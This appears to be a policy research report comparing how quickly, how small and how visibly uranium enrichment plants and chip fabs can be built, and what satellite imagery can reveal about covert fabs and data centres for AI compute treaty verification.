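North Korea built its new enrichment plant above ground and much faster. CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) dates the work from satellite images:

1. In mid-December 2024, workers dug large square holes of the kind used for concrete footings. They then demolished most of a small support compound on the site.
2. By April 2025 the footings were in place and a two-storey steel frame was going up. Workers were also building a security wall.
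3. By 6 June 2025 the building was largely complete on the outside. Two small fuel tanks stood beside it, and support buildings had begun to appear.
4. In April 2026 the site also had a probable standby generator building. Objects and people around the main building suggested that indoor work was continuing.

The IAEA puts the end of the exterior work slightly earlier, in May 2025, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*. Either way, the shell took five or six months.

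North Korea's leader visited the plant on 3 June 2026, and state media published photographs. Reuters reported that the IAEA matched them to the building and concluded that it could hold up to 28 cascades on its two floors. Centrifuges were therefore in place less than 18 months after digging began. It is less clear when enrichment started. *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* mentions signs that part of the cooling system was running in early 2026, but this could also have been a test.

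Several things favoured a short build. The building is far smaller than a commercial fab or enrichment plant, and it has an ordinary steel frame. It stands inside an existing nuclear complex with its own workforce and roads. North Korea had also built a similar plant at Kangson, so its engineers were repeating a design.

### Adding centrifuges inside a finished shell

An enrichment plant can start with one cascade and add more indoors. Urenco says it started three new cascades at its New Mexico plant in 2025, the first in May and the third on 16 December. They are part of the 700,000-SWU expansion due by 2027, which will raise the plant's capacity by 15 percent. That increase is nearly 150 times the capacity the 1,000-machine plant would need.

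At Natanz, Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges running by November 2007 and more than 18,000 installed before the strikes of June 2025, all in halls it had covered two decades before the strikes. The outside of such a building shows the maximum number of centrifuges it could hold but not how many are installed.

Fabs are also equipped gradually. NIST estimated that the tools TSMC had bought or installed for phase 1 by April 2024 would support 50 to 70 percent of that phase's planned output. But making even the first chip requires every type of tool and the water, gas and exhaust systems to run them, so more of a fab's outdoor equipment has to be ready before production starts than an enrichment plant's.

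### How long the work is visible

The table shows the open period, from the start of construction until the exterior was complete. For Arizona phase 1 and New Mexico, the period ends when the first machines were installed. For Natanz, it ends when the halls were covered with earth. For Fordow, it ends in October 2009, when inspectors first visited and found the plant at an advanced stage of construction. Ranges are used where a date is given only as a year or part of a year. The periods for Emeishan and Fordow start when work resumed, in 2019 and 2006 respectively.

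| Plant | Months open to view | Months to first production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona phase 1 | 20 | 42–44 |
| Arizona phase 2 | 35–46 | 65–70 (planned) |
| Kumamoto | 20 | about 32 |
| Guanlan, Shenzhen | no figure | about 36 |
| New Mexico plant | 29–40 | 46 |
| Emeishan, third plant | 23–34 | 37–48 |
| Natanz | about 36 | about 72 |
| Fordow | at least 34 | 60–71 |
| New Yongbyon building | 5–6 | under 18, to centrifuges in place |

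Total duration does not distinguish fabs from enrichment plants. Natanz and Fordow took longer than any fab in the table, except possibly Arizona phase 2, mainly because of politics and the difficulty of learning to run centrifuges. Those delays added little construction for outsiders to observe, but gave them more time to discover the plants in other ways.

The periods when the buildings were open to view also overlap, and they seem to depend more on a building's size than on its product. The two commercial enrichment plants were open for at least as long as Kumamoto and Arizona phase 1. Yongbyon is the exception because the building is small. A fab of that size might also have walls and a roof within a year, although it would still need gas, water and cooling equipment installed outside.

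Observers also may not recognise a plant even if its construction is visible for a long time. Work at Fordow had been visible from above for about three years, counting only from 2006, before the public learned what the site was.

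## How small each plant can be made

A centrifuge plant shrinks almost in proportion to its output because it consists of many copies of one small machine, but a fab shrinks far less. If a fifth of a full-size fab's requirements don't depend on its output, a fab making 100,000 large AI chips a year would draw about 25 MW of power, 125 times as much as the 1,000-machine centrifuge plant. Its cleanroom would cover about 12,000 square metres, which is large but not extraordinary for a factory floor.

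### Removing centrifuges

If an operator removes half the centrifuges from every stage of a cascade, the plant makes half as much uranium at the same enrichment and needs about half the floor space and power. The number of stages sets the lower limit, since the gas has to pass through all of them to reach the target enrichment. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that even first-generation machines need only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade, so this limit is low. The 1,000-machine plant would have almost 30 machines per stage if it had 35 stages, which is still well above the minimum. Iran's first complete cascade, which it began testing in April 2006, had 164 machines.

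The same modular design lets commercial plants expand. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser) analyses a reference plant of 4 million SWU a year, built from eight units of 500,000 each. The 1,000-machine plant would have about 1 percent of the capacity of one such unit.

Better centrifuges shrink the plant further. The Wisconsin Project, a US group that studies nuclear proliferation, estimates that Iran's IR-2m could do the same enrichment as the IR-1 in about one-fifth of the space.

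Starting with enriched uranium also reduces the number of machines needed. Habib estimates that a plant fed with uranium enriched to 4.4 percent needs about 300 machines instead of 1,000. That number falls to about 160 if the operator discards uranium at 2 percent instead of 0.32 percent, but the plant then needs 917 kilograms of enriched feed instead of 547.

However, inspectors may be watching the plant that supplies the enriched feed. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* estimates that a plant like Fordow, fed with reactor-grade uranium from Natanz, could produce enough for one bomb in about seven months even at a low production rate, but that inspectors at Natanz would soon have noticed the missing uranium. Inspectors need access to detect such a loss, and Iran has not allowed it at the bombed sites. Iran would still need centrifuges at the new site to enrich its surviving stockpile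 in secret. Iran Watch notes that Iran had nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges installed but not running before the June 2025 strikes, and that some may be salvageable.

### Kemp's argument

Kemp (2014) makes the best-known case that small centrifuge plants defeat efforts to control them, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT who had advised the US State Department, argues that nearly all states can build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials, and that a secret programme using such machines is enormously difficult to detect. If both claims are true, controls on technology cannot stop a determined state, and governments should address the reasons states want weapons.

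Kemp, quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), writes that a centrifuge plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it for perhaps $20 million. Kemp's description is consistent with Habib's figures of 500 square metres and 200 kilowatts. By contrast, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres (18 hectares) under one roof and employed 12,000 people at its peak.

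Kemp supports the claim about technical ability with the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and with once-secret American and British government studies. Iran's history partly supports the claim about secrecy. Wood and colleagues recount that Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and parts in 1987, and that outsiders exposed the programme only in 2002. But those parts came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology, so Iran is a poor example of a state working alone. Libya bought from the same network but never built a working plant. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that states still need to know how to run a research programme, and that institutions were the obstacle in Libya and possibly Iraq.

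A plant that is hard to detect remotely may still be discovered in other ways. Natanz and Fordow both became public more than two years before their main cascades started enriching uranium. Both were much larger than Kemp's cafeteria-sized plant, however, so their exposure is weak evidence of how long a plant of the minimum size could stay hidden. Kemp's argument is strongest for a state that already has competent engineers and needs only a few bombs' worth of uranium.

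### What a fab cannot leave out

The number of tools of one type that a fab needs is

tools = wafers per month × passes per wafer / passes one tool can handle per month,

rounded up to a whole number. The rounding hardly matters in a large fab but dominates in a small one. With the earlier assumptions of 14 EUV layers per wafer and 45,000 exposures a month per scanner, 20,000 wafers a month need about six scanners. A thousand wafers need

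1,000 × 14 / 45,000 ≈ 0.3 scanners.

A small fab must still install whole machines, so most of its furnaces, etchers, implanters and measuring instruments will stand idle for most of the month.

A leading-edge process has many hundreds of steps, but the steps share tools. Suppose they need 150 types of tool. An Arizona phase has about 1,000 tools, or nearly seven of each type on average, so one of each would be 15 percent of the full set. A line with no duplicates stops whenever a tool breaks down. Adding a second copy of the 50 least reliable types brings the total to 200 tools, or 20 percent of the full set.

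The support systems are also hard to shrink. A fab with only one etcher for a certain film still needs the etching gas, a cabinet to store it safely, a pump, exhaust treatment and a drain for the scrubber water. The pipes and tanks can be smaller, but the fab must have a hydrofluoric acid line even if few wafers need it.

To save space, a small fab can run several recipes on one tool, which a commercial fab avoids because switching wastes time and can contaminate wafers. It can also outsource work whose products can be shipped, such as making masks, the patterned plates used in lithography. These measures might bring the fixed part closer to 10 percent, but would lower yield, the share of chips that work, somewhat.

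### Research and pilot lines

Research lines give a rough check on these numbers, because they process advanced wafers in small quantities. The Belgian research centre imec has about 12,000 square metres of cleanroom, a fifth of the area of one TSMC phase. Some of that space serves older wafer sizes and work unrelated to processors, so a single-purpose line could be smaller. But imec develops process steps and does not have to deliver thousands of working processors, so a production line might need more space.

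Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to bring leading-edge chipmaking back to Japan, is a better test of what is needed to get from a building to chips. It broke ground on its first fab, in Hokkaido, in September 2023, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). An EUV scanner arrived in December 2024, and the pilot line started in April 2025, 19 months after groundbreaking. The building site covers 5.29 hectares (Fortune, 2024), about a third of the plot for a TSMC phase in Taiwan.

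Rapidus designed the fab at that site for large-scale production, so the site is not evidence that a fab can be small. The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's plan for a chip industry in Hokkaido, *フィジカル・インテリジェント・システムの中核を担う半導体 戦略産業クラスター計画（北海道地域）*, has the fab starting volume production at several thousand wafers a month and reaching 25,000 a month at full operation. The pilot line therefore occupies part of a full-size plant.

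Rapidus is more informative about what had to be in place before the first sale:

- Japan's Cabinet Office's *各プロジェクトの概要* (2023) records that the project needed new sewers and roads, and warns that failing to build them could seriously affect all of it. The land set aside covers 128 hectares.
- A pipeline is under construction to bring industrial water to the fab from the Tomakomai area, according to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat.
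- The Cabinet Office expected about 1,000 employees once the factory was operating. Rapidus had already passed 1,000 by December 2025, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026), a progress report from the Japanese industry ministry.
- The business plan allots about 2.6 trillion yen to research and development and 1.6 trillion to production equipment, as METI sets out. Together that is about $28 billion at 150 yen to the dollar, or 1,400 times Kemp's price for a centrifuge plant.

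Some of this spending is due to the goal of making 2-nanometre chips in volume, and a state that accepted older chips would spend less. But most of the budget goes on learning to make the chips at all, and a smaller factory would not reduce that cost much.

Rapidus has been slow to learn the process, even though IBM's laboratory in Albany, New York, worked on it with the company. The Hokkaido line made working transistors in July 2025. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, reports that the company was still having trouble in November 2026 with SRAM, the fast memory built into every processor. Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Rapidus will make simpler chips first and has delayed volume production of high-end AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later. By then the pilot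 line will have been running for at least three years.

### An estimate for a small fab

A simple model divides each requirement into a fixed part and a part that grows with output:

requirement = full-size requirement × [f + (1 − f) × w / 20,000]

where f is the fixed share and w is wafer starts per month. The full-size values are the ones used for Arizona phase 1: 58,000 square metres of cleanroom, 119 MW and 18,000 cubic metres of city water a day. With f at 20 percent, a fab making 1,000 wafers a month needs 24 percent of each.

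The table uses that value throughout. It assumes 60 large AI chips per wafer, of which half work.

| Wafer starts a month | Cleanroom (m²) | Power (MW) | City water (m³ a day) | Working AI chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 | 12,000 | 25 | 3,800 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 14,000 | 29 | 4,300 | 360,000 |
| 3,000 | 19,000 | 38 | 5,800 | 1.1 million |
| 5,000 | 23,000 | 48 | 7,200 | 1.8 million |

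The 275-wafer fab is the closest match for the 1,000-machine plant. The earlier estimates, which scaled everything in proportion to output, were 1.6 MW and 250 cubic metres of water for this fab. Including the fixed part raises both figures about fifteenfold. The water column is the least certain. Most rinsing happens only when there are wafers to rinse, so the fixed share of water use is probably below 20 percent. Recycling could reduce the intake further.

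The fixed share is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Fixed share | 1,000 wafers a month | 5,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,900 m², 6 MW | 14,500 m², 30 MW |
| 10 percent | 8,400 m², 17 MW | 19,000 m², 39 MW |
| 20 percent | 14,000 m², 29 MW | 23,000 m², 48 MW |
| 40 percent | 25,000 m², 51 MW | 32,000 m², 65 MW |

Going from 10 to 40 percent triples the power estimate for the smaller fab but raises the larger fab's by about two-thirds. The estimate is least certain for very small fabs, which matter most for concealment. But even at 10 percent, a fab making 1,000 wafers a month would use 85 times as much power as the 1,000-machine centrifuge plant.

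A state that is bad at making chips would waste money, materials and time, but it would not need a much bigger plant, because a large part of the plant's size doesn't depend on how many wafers it processes. If only 10 percent of the chips worked instead of 50, making 100,000 working chips a year would take about 1,400 wafers a month instead of 275, but power demand would rise only from 25 to 30 MW.

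These figures cover only the processor. An Nvidia H100 also contains several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from a different kind of fab, and a packaging plant has to join the parts. A state would have to build those plants too, or obtain the memory elsewhere.

### Whether a covert fab is feasible

In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that fabs capable of making frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build covertly today. They expect this to remain true in the coming years. But if a violation came to need less computing power, they think simpler and smaller fabs would be enough and covert construction would become feasible.

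They give no estimate of the smallest workable fab, and the numbers above support only half of their reasoning. A small fab's size might reveal it, but would not prevent anyone from building it. Any industrial state has the means to build a plant with 14,000 square metres of cleanroom and a 29 MW power supply. By an estimate they cite, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW.

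Complexity is a better argument than size against a secret leading-edge fab. Rapidus had an EUV scanner, a partner with a working research process and trillions of yen in state support, and it did not have to hide from its suppliers, yet it reportedly struggled to make memory cells. A secret project at the same technical level would face the same problems with less outside help, and it would have to get its scanners from ASML.

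The strongest counterargument is that a violator does not need the newest chips. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, reached volume production with a 7-nanometre-class process in 2023, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023). It did so without EUV, five years after TSMC reached the same generation. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, was also made on a 7-nanometre process without EUV. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023, was trained on about 25,000 AI chips. At 30 working chips per wafer, those chips would take about 833 wafers, less than a month's output for a fab making 1,000 wafers a month.

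GPT-4 is far behind the best models of 2026, but using more chips can also make up for the lower performance of older ones. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so 300,000 A100s roughly match 100,000 H100s. Making them would take about 830 wafers a month. If a 7-nanometre fab has similar requirements to Arizona phase 1, the fab's power demand rises only from 25 to 28 MW. Most of the extra electricity is used later, in the data centre, where A100s need about 70 percent more than H100s for the same work.

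SMIC used foreign-made tools and is a large, well-known manufacturer with years of experience, so its success does not show that a state could do this covertly. Foreign fabs made two Chinese-designed chips that rivalled the A100, Huawei's Ascend 910 and Biren's BR100, until US export controls stopped them in October 2022. High-bandwidth memory is another obstacle, since only three companies make it, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But these are problems of supply and skill, and China is working on both. A covert fab for older AI chips looks out of reach for most states, but not for one that already has an experienced chip industry and makes many of its own tools.

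Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that even when covert fabs become feasible, they will be easier to find than the hidden data centres that would use their chips. This is true for small numbers of chips. By their estimate, 10,000 H100s draw 10 MW, while in the model any fab draws at least 24 MW with a 20 percent fixed share. At 100,000 H100s, a single data centre would draw about 100 MW, and the fab that made the chips in a year would draw only 25 MW. The owner could, however, divide the chips among ten buildings of 10 MW each, whereas dividing the fab would mean buying most of the tools again for every site.

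The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of chips equivalent to 16 H100s. One wafer holds about 30 working H100 chips at a 50 percent yield, so under a limit this low even a research line matters, and inspectors would have to look for the smallest line that works at all. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. That approach is more promising because a fab needs a fixed set of tools however little it produces. Even a state making a few hundred wafers a month would have to buy or build about 150 types of tool.

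## What satellites can see

Commercial satellites can photograph any building large enough to hold a fab or a centrifuge plant, but the images are rarely enough to establish what the building is for. Cooling towers, gas plants and substations help identify a full-size fab, while a small centrifuge plant has almost nothing outside to distinguish it from other buildings. In most known cases, analysts learned a hidden plant's purpose from people or documents and used images to find the site or check the claim.

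### Optical, thermal and radar sensors

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, as an ordinary camera does. Their resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) reports that several companies now offer images at 25 centimetres or better, sharp enough to show people, and that larger fleets can image the whole globe daily at 50 centimetres. In 2010 the best affordable images had a resolution of about one metre.

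In satellite images with 50-centimetre pixels, the new enrichment building at Yongbyon covers 96 by 240 pixels, so even a small plant is easy to make out. Shadows also reveal a building's height. With the sun 40 degrees above the horizon, a 26-metre fab casts a shadow 31 metres long, twice as long as that of a building in the New Mexico design.

Thermal infrared sensors record the radiation that surfaces give off, from which analysts work out how warm the surfaces are. The resolution of these sensors has improved faster than predicted. In 2021, the German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* listed pixels of 90 and 120 metres for the two sensors then available and predicted nothing better for some years. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes a commercial satellite, HotSat-2, that takes thermal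 images at 3.5 metres by day and night.

Radar satellites send out their own pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work in darkness and through most cloud. Combining echoes from many points along the satellite's path makes the image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. Metal edges and corners reflect strongly, which makes tanks, pipe racks and substations stand out. Analysts can also compare images from two passes along the same path to find changes too small to notice by eye. Korda describes a road into a nuclear site that looked ordinary in an optical image, but the radar comparison showed that construction work or heavy vehicles had disturbed its surface between the two passes.

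| Sensor | What it records | Finest commercial resolution | Revisit time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | Reflected sunlight | 25 cm or better | Daily worldwide, at 50 cm | Cloud, darkness |
| Thermal infrared | Heat radiated by surfaces | 3.5 m | 16 days for each Landsat satellite, at about 100 m | Cloud, insulated roofs |
| Radar | Echoes of the satellite's pulses | 25 cm | A day or less for a chosen site | Hard to interpret |

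The sharpest images cover little ground. According to the German Foreign Office's list, one leading optical satellite images a strip about 13 kilometres wide, and the highest-resolution radar modes capture scenes about 5 kilometres wide. The list also describes watching a single site almost continuously as difficult, even with large fleets of satellites.

### Noticing a plant, recognising it and telling whether it runs

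Noticing a new building is mostly a search problem. James Crawford, founder of the image-analysis company Orbital Insight, estimated that looking at the whole Earth every day would take 8 million analysts, according to Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran’s Nascent Centrifuge Factory*. Software now does much of this work by flagging places that have changed. Construction is easier to spot because it changes a site for months or years.

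Recognising a building's purpose is harder because so many buildings look alike. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, one of which is a hidden fab, and software wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Analysts would have about 1,000 false leads to check, and would need another identifying feature, or a tip, to shorten the list.

To tell whether a known plant is running, analysts need signs of activity such as heat, steam, deliveries and parked cars. The German Foreign Office notes that heat can be the essential sign of operation, and that confirming a shutdown is much easier than measuring output. Satellite images might show that a fab is running, but not whether it is making 5,000 or 20,000 wafers a month.

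### The features of a fab from above

Satellites can record several outdoor features of a fab. The table lists the best sensor for each one and the other places where an analyst might find the same feature.

| Feature | Best sensor | What it suggests | Where else it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof of several hectares | Optical, radar | A large factory | Warehouses, car plants |
| Perforated cleanroom slab, before the roof is on | Optical | A chip or display plant | Few places |
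| Rows of cooling towers | Optical; thermal at night | A large heat load | Data centres, chemical plants |
| Gas plant with a tall column and tanks | Optical, radar | A constant need for pure gases | Steelworks, refineries |
| Large substation | Optical, radar | A load of tens of megawatts or more | Any heavy industry |
| Enclosed bridge between buildings | Optical | Movement of goods or people between them | Hospitals, other factories |

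The number of cooling towers indicates how much heat a plant releases. If each tower unit can release 4 to 5 MW, Arizona phase 1 needs 24 to 30 units. Each unit has a fan several metres wide, and a five-metre fan is 20 pixels across at the best resolution, so an analyst can count the units.

Even a few cooling towers can help identify a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures showing that 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips fits in about 2,000 square metres, so towers beside it are unusual for a building of that size. Towers are weaker evidence of a fab, because they are common at buildings as large as a fab. The 25 MW fab estimated for 100,000 AI chips a year would need only five or six units, no more than a large hospital campus might have.

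A gas plant is better evidence of a fab. Suppliers make the fab's nitrogen by cooling air until it turns liquid and then distilling it in a column tens of metres high. A tall column beside a wide, windowless building with many cooling towers points to a chip or display factory much more strongly than any of the three features alone.

### Why most of the heat is hard to see

Suppose that the planned electrical load of phase 1 leaves as heat, spread evenly over the 10 hectares that the main building and its utilities might cover:

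119,000,000 W / 100,000 m² ≈ 1,200 W/m²

That is slightly stronger than full midday sunlight. The 1,000-machine plant releases 200 kW, and in a pixel 100 metres across this comes to

200,000 W / 10,000 m² = 20 W/m².

A surface in light wind loses very roughly 15 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings. Twenty watts per square metre would therefore warm the pixel by just over 1 degree. A good thermal sensor can measure such a difference, but neighbouring roofs, car parks and fields often differ by much more, so the small plant would not stand out.

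The same rule overestimates the fab's warming, predicting that its 10 hectares would be 80 degrees warmer than the land around it. Most of the heat leaves through the cooling towers, where most of it goes into evaporating water. Evaporation absorbs heat without raising the temperature, so a thermal sensor does not detect that heat. The vapour releases it only when it condenses, which may be high in the air or far downwind.

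The earlier comparison of water intake and discharge implies that phase 1 would lose about 100 MW this way. That would leave only about 19 MW of the electrical load to warm the air and surfaces, or 190 watts per square metre over the same area. The fab would still release nearly ten times as much detectable heat per square metre as the small plant, but far less than its power use suggests.

In a thermal image, a working cooling tower can look cooler than its surroundings. On a Phoenix afternoon at 41 °C and 15 percent humidity, evaporation can cool the water towards 21 °C, while nearby asphalt may be above 60 °C. On a winter night, the tower is warmer than almost everything around it. In cold, damp air, its vapour also forms a white plume that an optical satellite can photograph. The same fab might therefore stand out in Hokkaido in January but not in Arizona in July.

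Sharper thermal sensors make small plants somewhat easier to detect. At a resolution of 3.5 metres, a rooftop cooling unit fills a pixel or two and could stand out from a cold roof, but so could the units on any shop or office. The new sensors are therefore more useful for checking whether a suspected plant is running than for finding one.

### Where the 10-megawatt limit comes from

Infrared imaging was proposed early in the AI verification literature. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls it particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because their chips give off so much heat. In later work, Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite surveillance reliable for data centres above roughly 10 MW and doubtful for smaller ones.

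Koopmanschap and Barten take their figure from a 2025 classifier by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure relies on one analysis and that intelligence agencies might do better.

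Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is easier than knowing where to look. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres from news, permits and satellite images, warns that it may miss many below 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Some of these are too obscure to appear in any news story or database that would prompt a search.

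A threshold of 10 MW separates the two industries fairly well. A fab making 100,000 AI chips a year would draw about 25 MW if a fifth of a full-size fab's requirements are fixed regardless of output, and 13 MW if a tenth are. It would draw less than 10 MW only if the fixed share were under about 7 percent. The enrichment plants that Iran and North Korea built in secret all fall below 10 MW. At Habib's figure of 200 watts per centrifuge, the 18,400 centrifuges in the underground halls at Natanz would draw 3.7 MW, those at Kangson 0.8 MW, and those in Fordow's original design 0.6 MW.

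The comparison is rough because the classifier was designed to find data centres. A fab has more outdoor equipment to recognise, but spreads its heat over a bigger building, so its cooling equipment looks less unusual.

### The Huawei-linked fabs in Shenzhen

The Guanlan complex in Shenzhen is the best public test of what satellite imagery can reveal about a fab whose owner avoids discussing it. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) links two of the complex's three plants to SwaySure, a memory maker, and SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking tools.

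Satellite images the Financial Times published in 2025 showed where the buildings stood, how large they were and when they went up, but a fab's exterior does not show which chips it makes. The claims about Huawei's role and the 7-nanometre chips came from people close to the manufacturers and from visits to the site, according to heise online.

The pictures also did not show whether the Huawei plant was running. TrendForce wrote that it would not be fully operational for at least a year, while heise online, summarizing the same newspaper article, wrote that it was already operating. Both could be right if the plant was processing test wafers, but an outside observer could not tell without knowing what was happening indoors.

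Well before the pictures, in 2023, Huawei was accused of building secret chip plants under other firms' names, according to IET's *New Huawei smartphone includes advanced China-made chip, surprising analysts*. DIGITIMES later described a network of regionally branded companies, most of them state-owned or backed by local governments, and said Huawei might have 20 sites in total, including research centres. The secrecy was about who owned the plants, which stood in full view.

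Satellite photographs cannot settle whether Huawei controls certain chip fabs, which was still an open question in 2026. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, reported that Huawei was working with SwaySure and the Chinese government on a memory plant in Shenzhen. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) relays claims from media reports and analysts' posts that Huawei effectively controls at least 11 fabs. Huawei denies this.

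### A bridge between two SMIC fabs

Imagery can reveal more when two buildings are physically connected. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes an enclosed bridge between two of SMIC's fabs. An automated overhead track inside the bridge can carry wafers between the buildings, so the two cleanrooms can work as one.

US export rules put one building on a restricted list because it made advanced chips, including chips for AI, but allowed the other to import many foreign tools because it officially made only older types. Patel and colleagues conclude that the restricted fab has access to its neighbour's tools. This is reasonable, since a wafer bridge has little use unless wafers cross it, but an image shows only the outside of the bridge. An inspector could count the two buildings as a single fab because of the bridge.

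Researchers found similar pairs elsewhere. Pengjin, a company that could still import Western tools, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, which was on the restricted list. Satellite pictures show that the sites are neighbours, but the alleged tie to Huawei comes from research into the companies' ownership.

Analysts also combine satellite imagery with documents to study data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used imagery to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and the demolition of villages to make room for it. Their evidence that much of the campus is for AI came from Huawei's documents.

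### A secret machine that only people revealed

China's prototype EUV lithography machine left no public trace that a satellite could have found. Reuters disclosed it in December 2025 in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, and Jacobs summarises the details in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. A team that included former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025 in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. It fills almost a whole factory floor there. Some recruits worked under false names and carried matching identity cards.

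The public learned of the machine less than a year after it was complete, but only because people familiar with the project talked to Reuters. Even a machine far larger than ASML's fits inside an ordinary industrial building, and a typical scanner draws only about 1.2 MW.

The account relies on anonymous sources, but WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, has since confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still made no chips by August 2026. The case therefore shows that a state can hide the development of a key tool, which is a much smaller task than hiding a working fab.

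### How the enrichment plants came to light

The open pits at Natanz were visible from the start, but large pits in the desert could have been for many things. In 2002 an exile group named the site, gave its location and linked it to nuclear work. IAEA inspectors saw the centrifuges in February 2003.

Analysts later tracked work on a new hall in the mountains south of Natanz without seeing the hall itself. According to Defense One, researchers at CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, used software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images taken between May 2018 and May 2021. They estimated that work began between 30 August and 14 September 2020 and found a ninefold rise in vehicles over the next three months. The hall was for assembling centrifuges, and its position beside Iran's main enrichment site made a nuclear purpose easy to suspect. Counting vehicles is more useful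 for monitoring a site already under suspicion than for finding a new one.

Fordow took longer to identify. From above it was a set of tunnel entrances on a military base, which could have led to a missile store or a command post. Britain, France and the United States publicly revealed it in September 2009. Albright and Pabian write that locating it "was not easy".

Kangson stayed out of public view longest. Lair and Lewis include a 2002 image of the building under construction and date its completion to 2003. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, where both work, publicly identified it in 2018, but some specialists continued to doubt that it was an enrichment plant. The most direct evidence came in September 2024, when North Korea published photographs of its leader among rows of centrifuges, in a hall that Lair and Lewis judge to be at Kangson.

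The new building at Yongbyon took only about six months to build from the first digging. On 9 June 2025 the IAEA drew attention to it because its size and features resembled Kangson's. Images from April had shown the central hall before builders finished the roof. Lair and Lewis point out that the hall is about 95 metres long, close to the 93 metres of two older halls at Yongbyon and the original ones at Kahuta in Pakistan. Khan, who ran Kahuta, had helped North Korea set up its programme, which plausibly explains the similar lengths.

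Analysts were already watching the Yongbyon complex and knew the design. They would have had much less information about a new design at an unfamiliar site.

| Site | Work visible from | Public identification | Delay | Main source of the identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2001 | August 2002 | 1–2 years | Exile group |
| Fordow | 2006, when work resumed | September 2009 | About 3 years | Three governments |
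| Kangson | 2002 or earlier | 2018 | About 16 years | Independent researchers |
| New Yongbyon building | December 2024 | June 2025 | 6 months | Resemblance to Kangson |
| Guanlan fabs | 2022 | 2023–2025 | 1–3 years | People and site visits |

These delays are probably shorter than the typical delay for a hidden plant, because the table can't include plants that nobody has found. They also measure how long it took the public to learn of each site, and governments may have known of some sites years earlier.

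A building's resemblance to a nuclear plant can also mislead. In 1998 the United States suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ni, but American inspectors who visited in 1999 found empty tunnels. CSIS cites the case as a reason to be cautious about calling any North Korean building nuclear before it has been inspected.

### Look-alikes and crowded industrial zones

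Several other plants could be mistaken for a fab in a satellite image. Display factories are the closest match, since they also have huge cleanrooms, pure gas supplies, water treatment and heavy cooling. A memory fab looks nearly identical to a logic fab from outside. Battery factories have similarly large roofs, but they need dry air more than filtered air and don't need a thick perforated slab, so an image taken during construction could rule out a battery factory. Data centres have similar cooling and substations but no chemical stores or large wastewater plants.

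The limits of satellite imagery matter less where inspectors can visit. A country may have a hundred or so chip and display plants, few enough for a treaty body to inspect them all, and anyone inside could tell a line of etchers from a display line. Satellites would then only have to produce a complete list of candidates. A small centrifuge plant resembles an ordinary workshop or warehouse, and there are too many of those for any inspectorate to visit.

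The first step is noticing a site, which is harder in an existing industrial zone, where new roofs, cranes and lorries attract no attention and the roads and power lines are already in place. The Guanlan fabs went up in such a zone. A large chip industry would also provide cover for one more fab, because the state would have legitimate reasons to order tools and build gas plants. Without that industry, anything similar would stand out as soon as the state built it.

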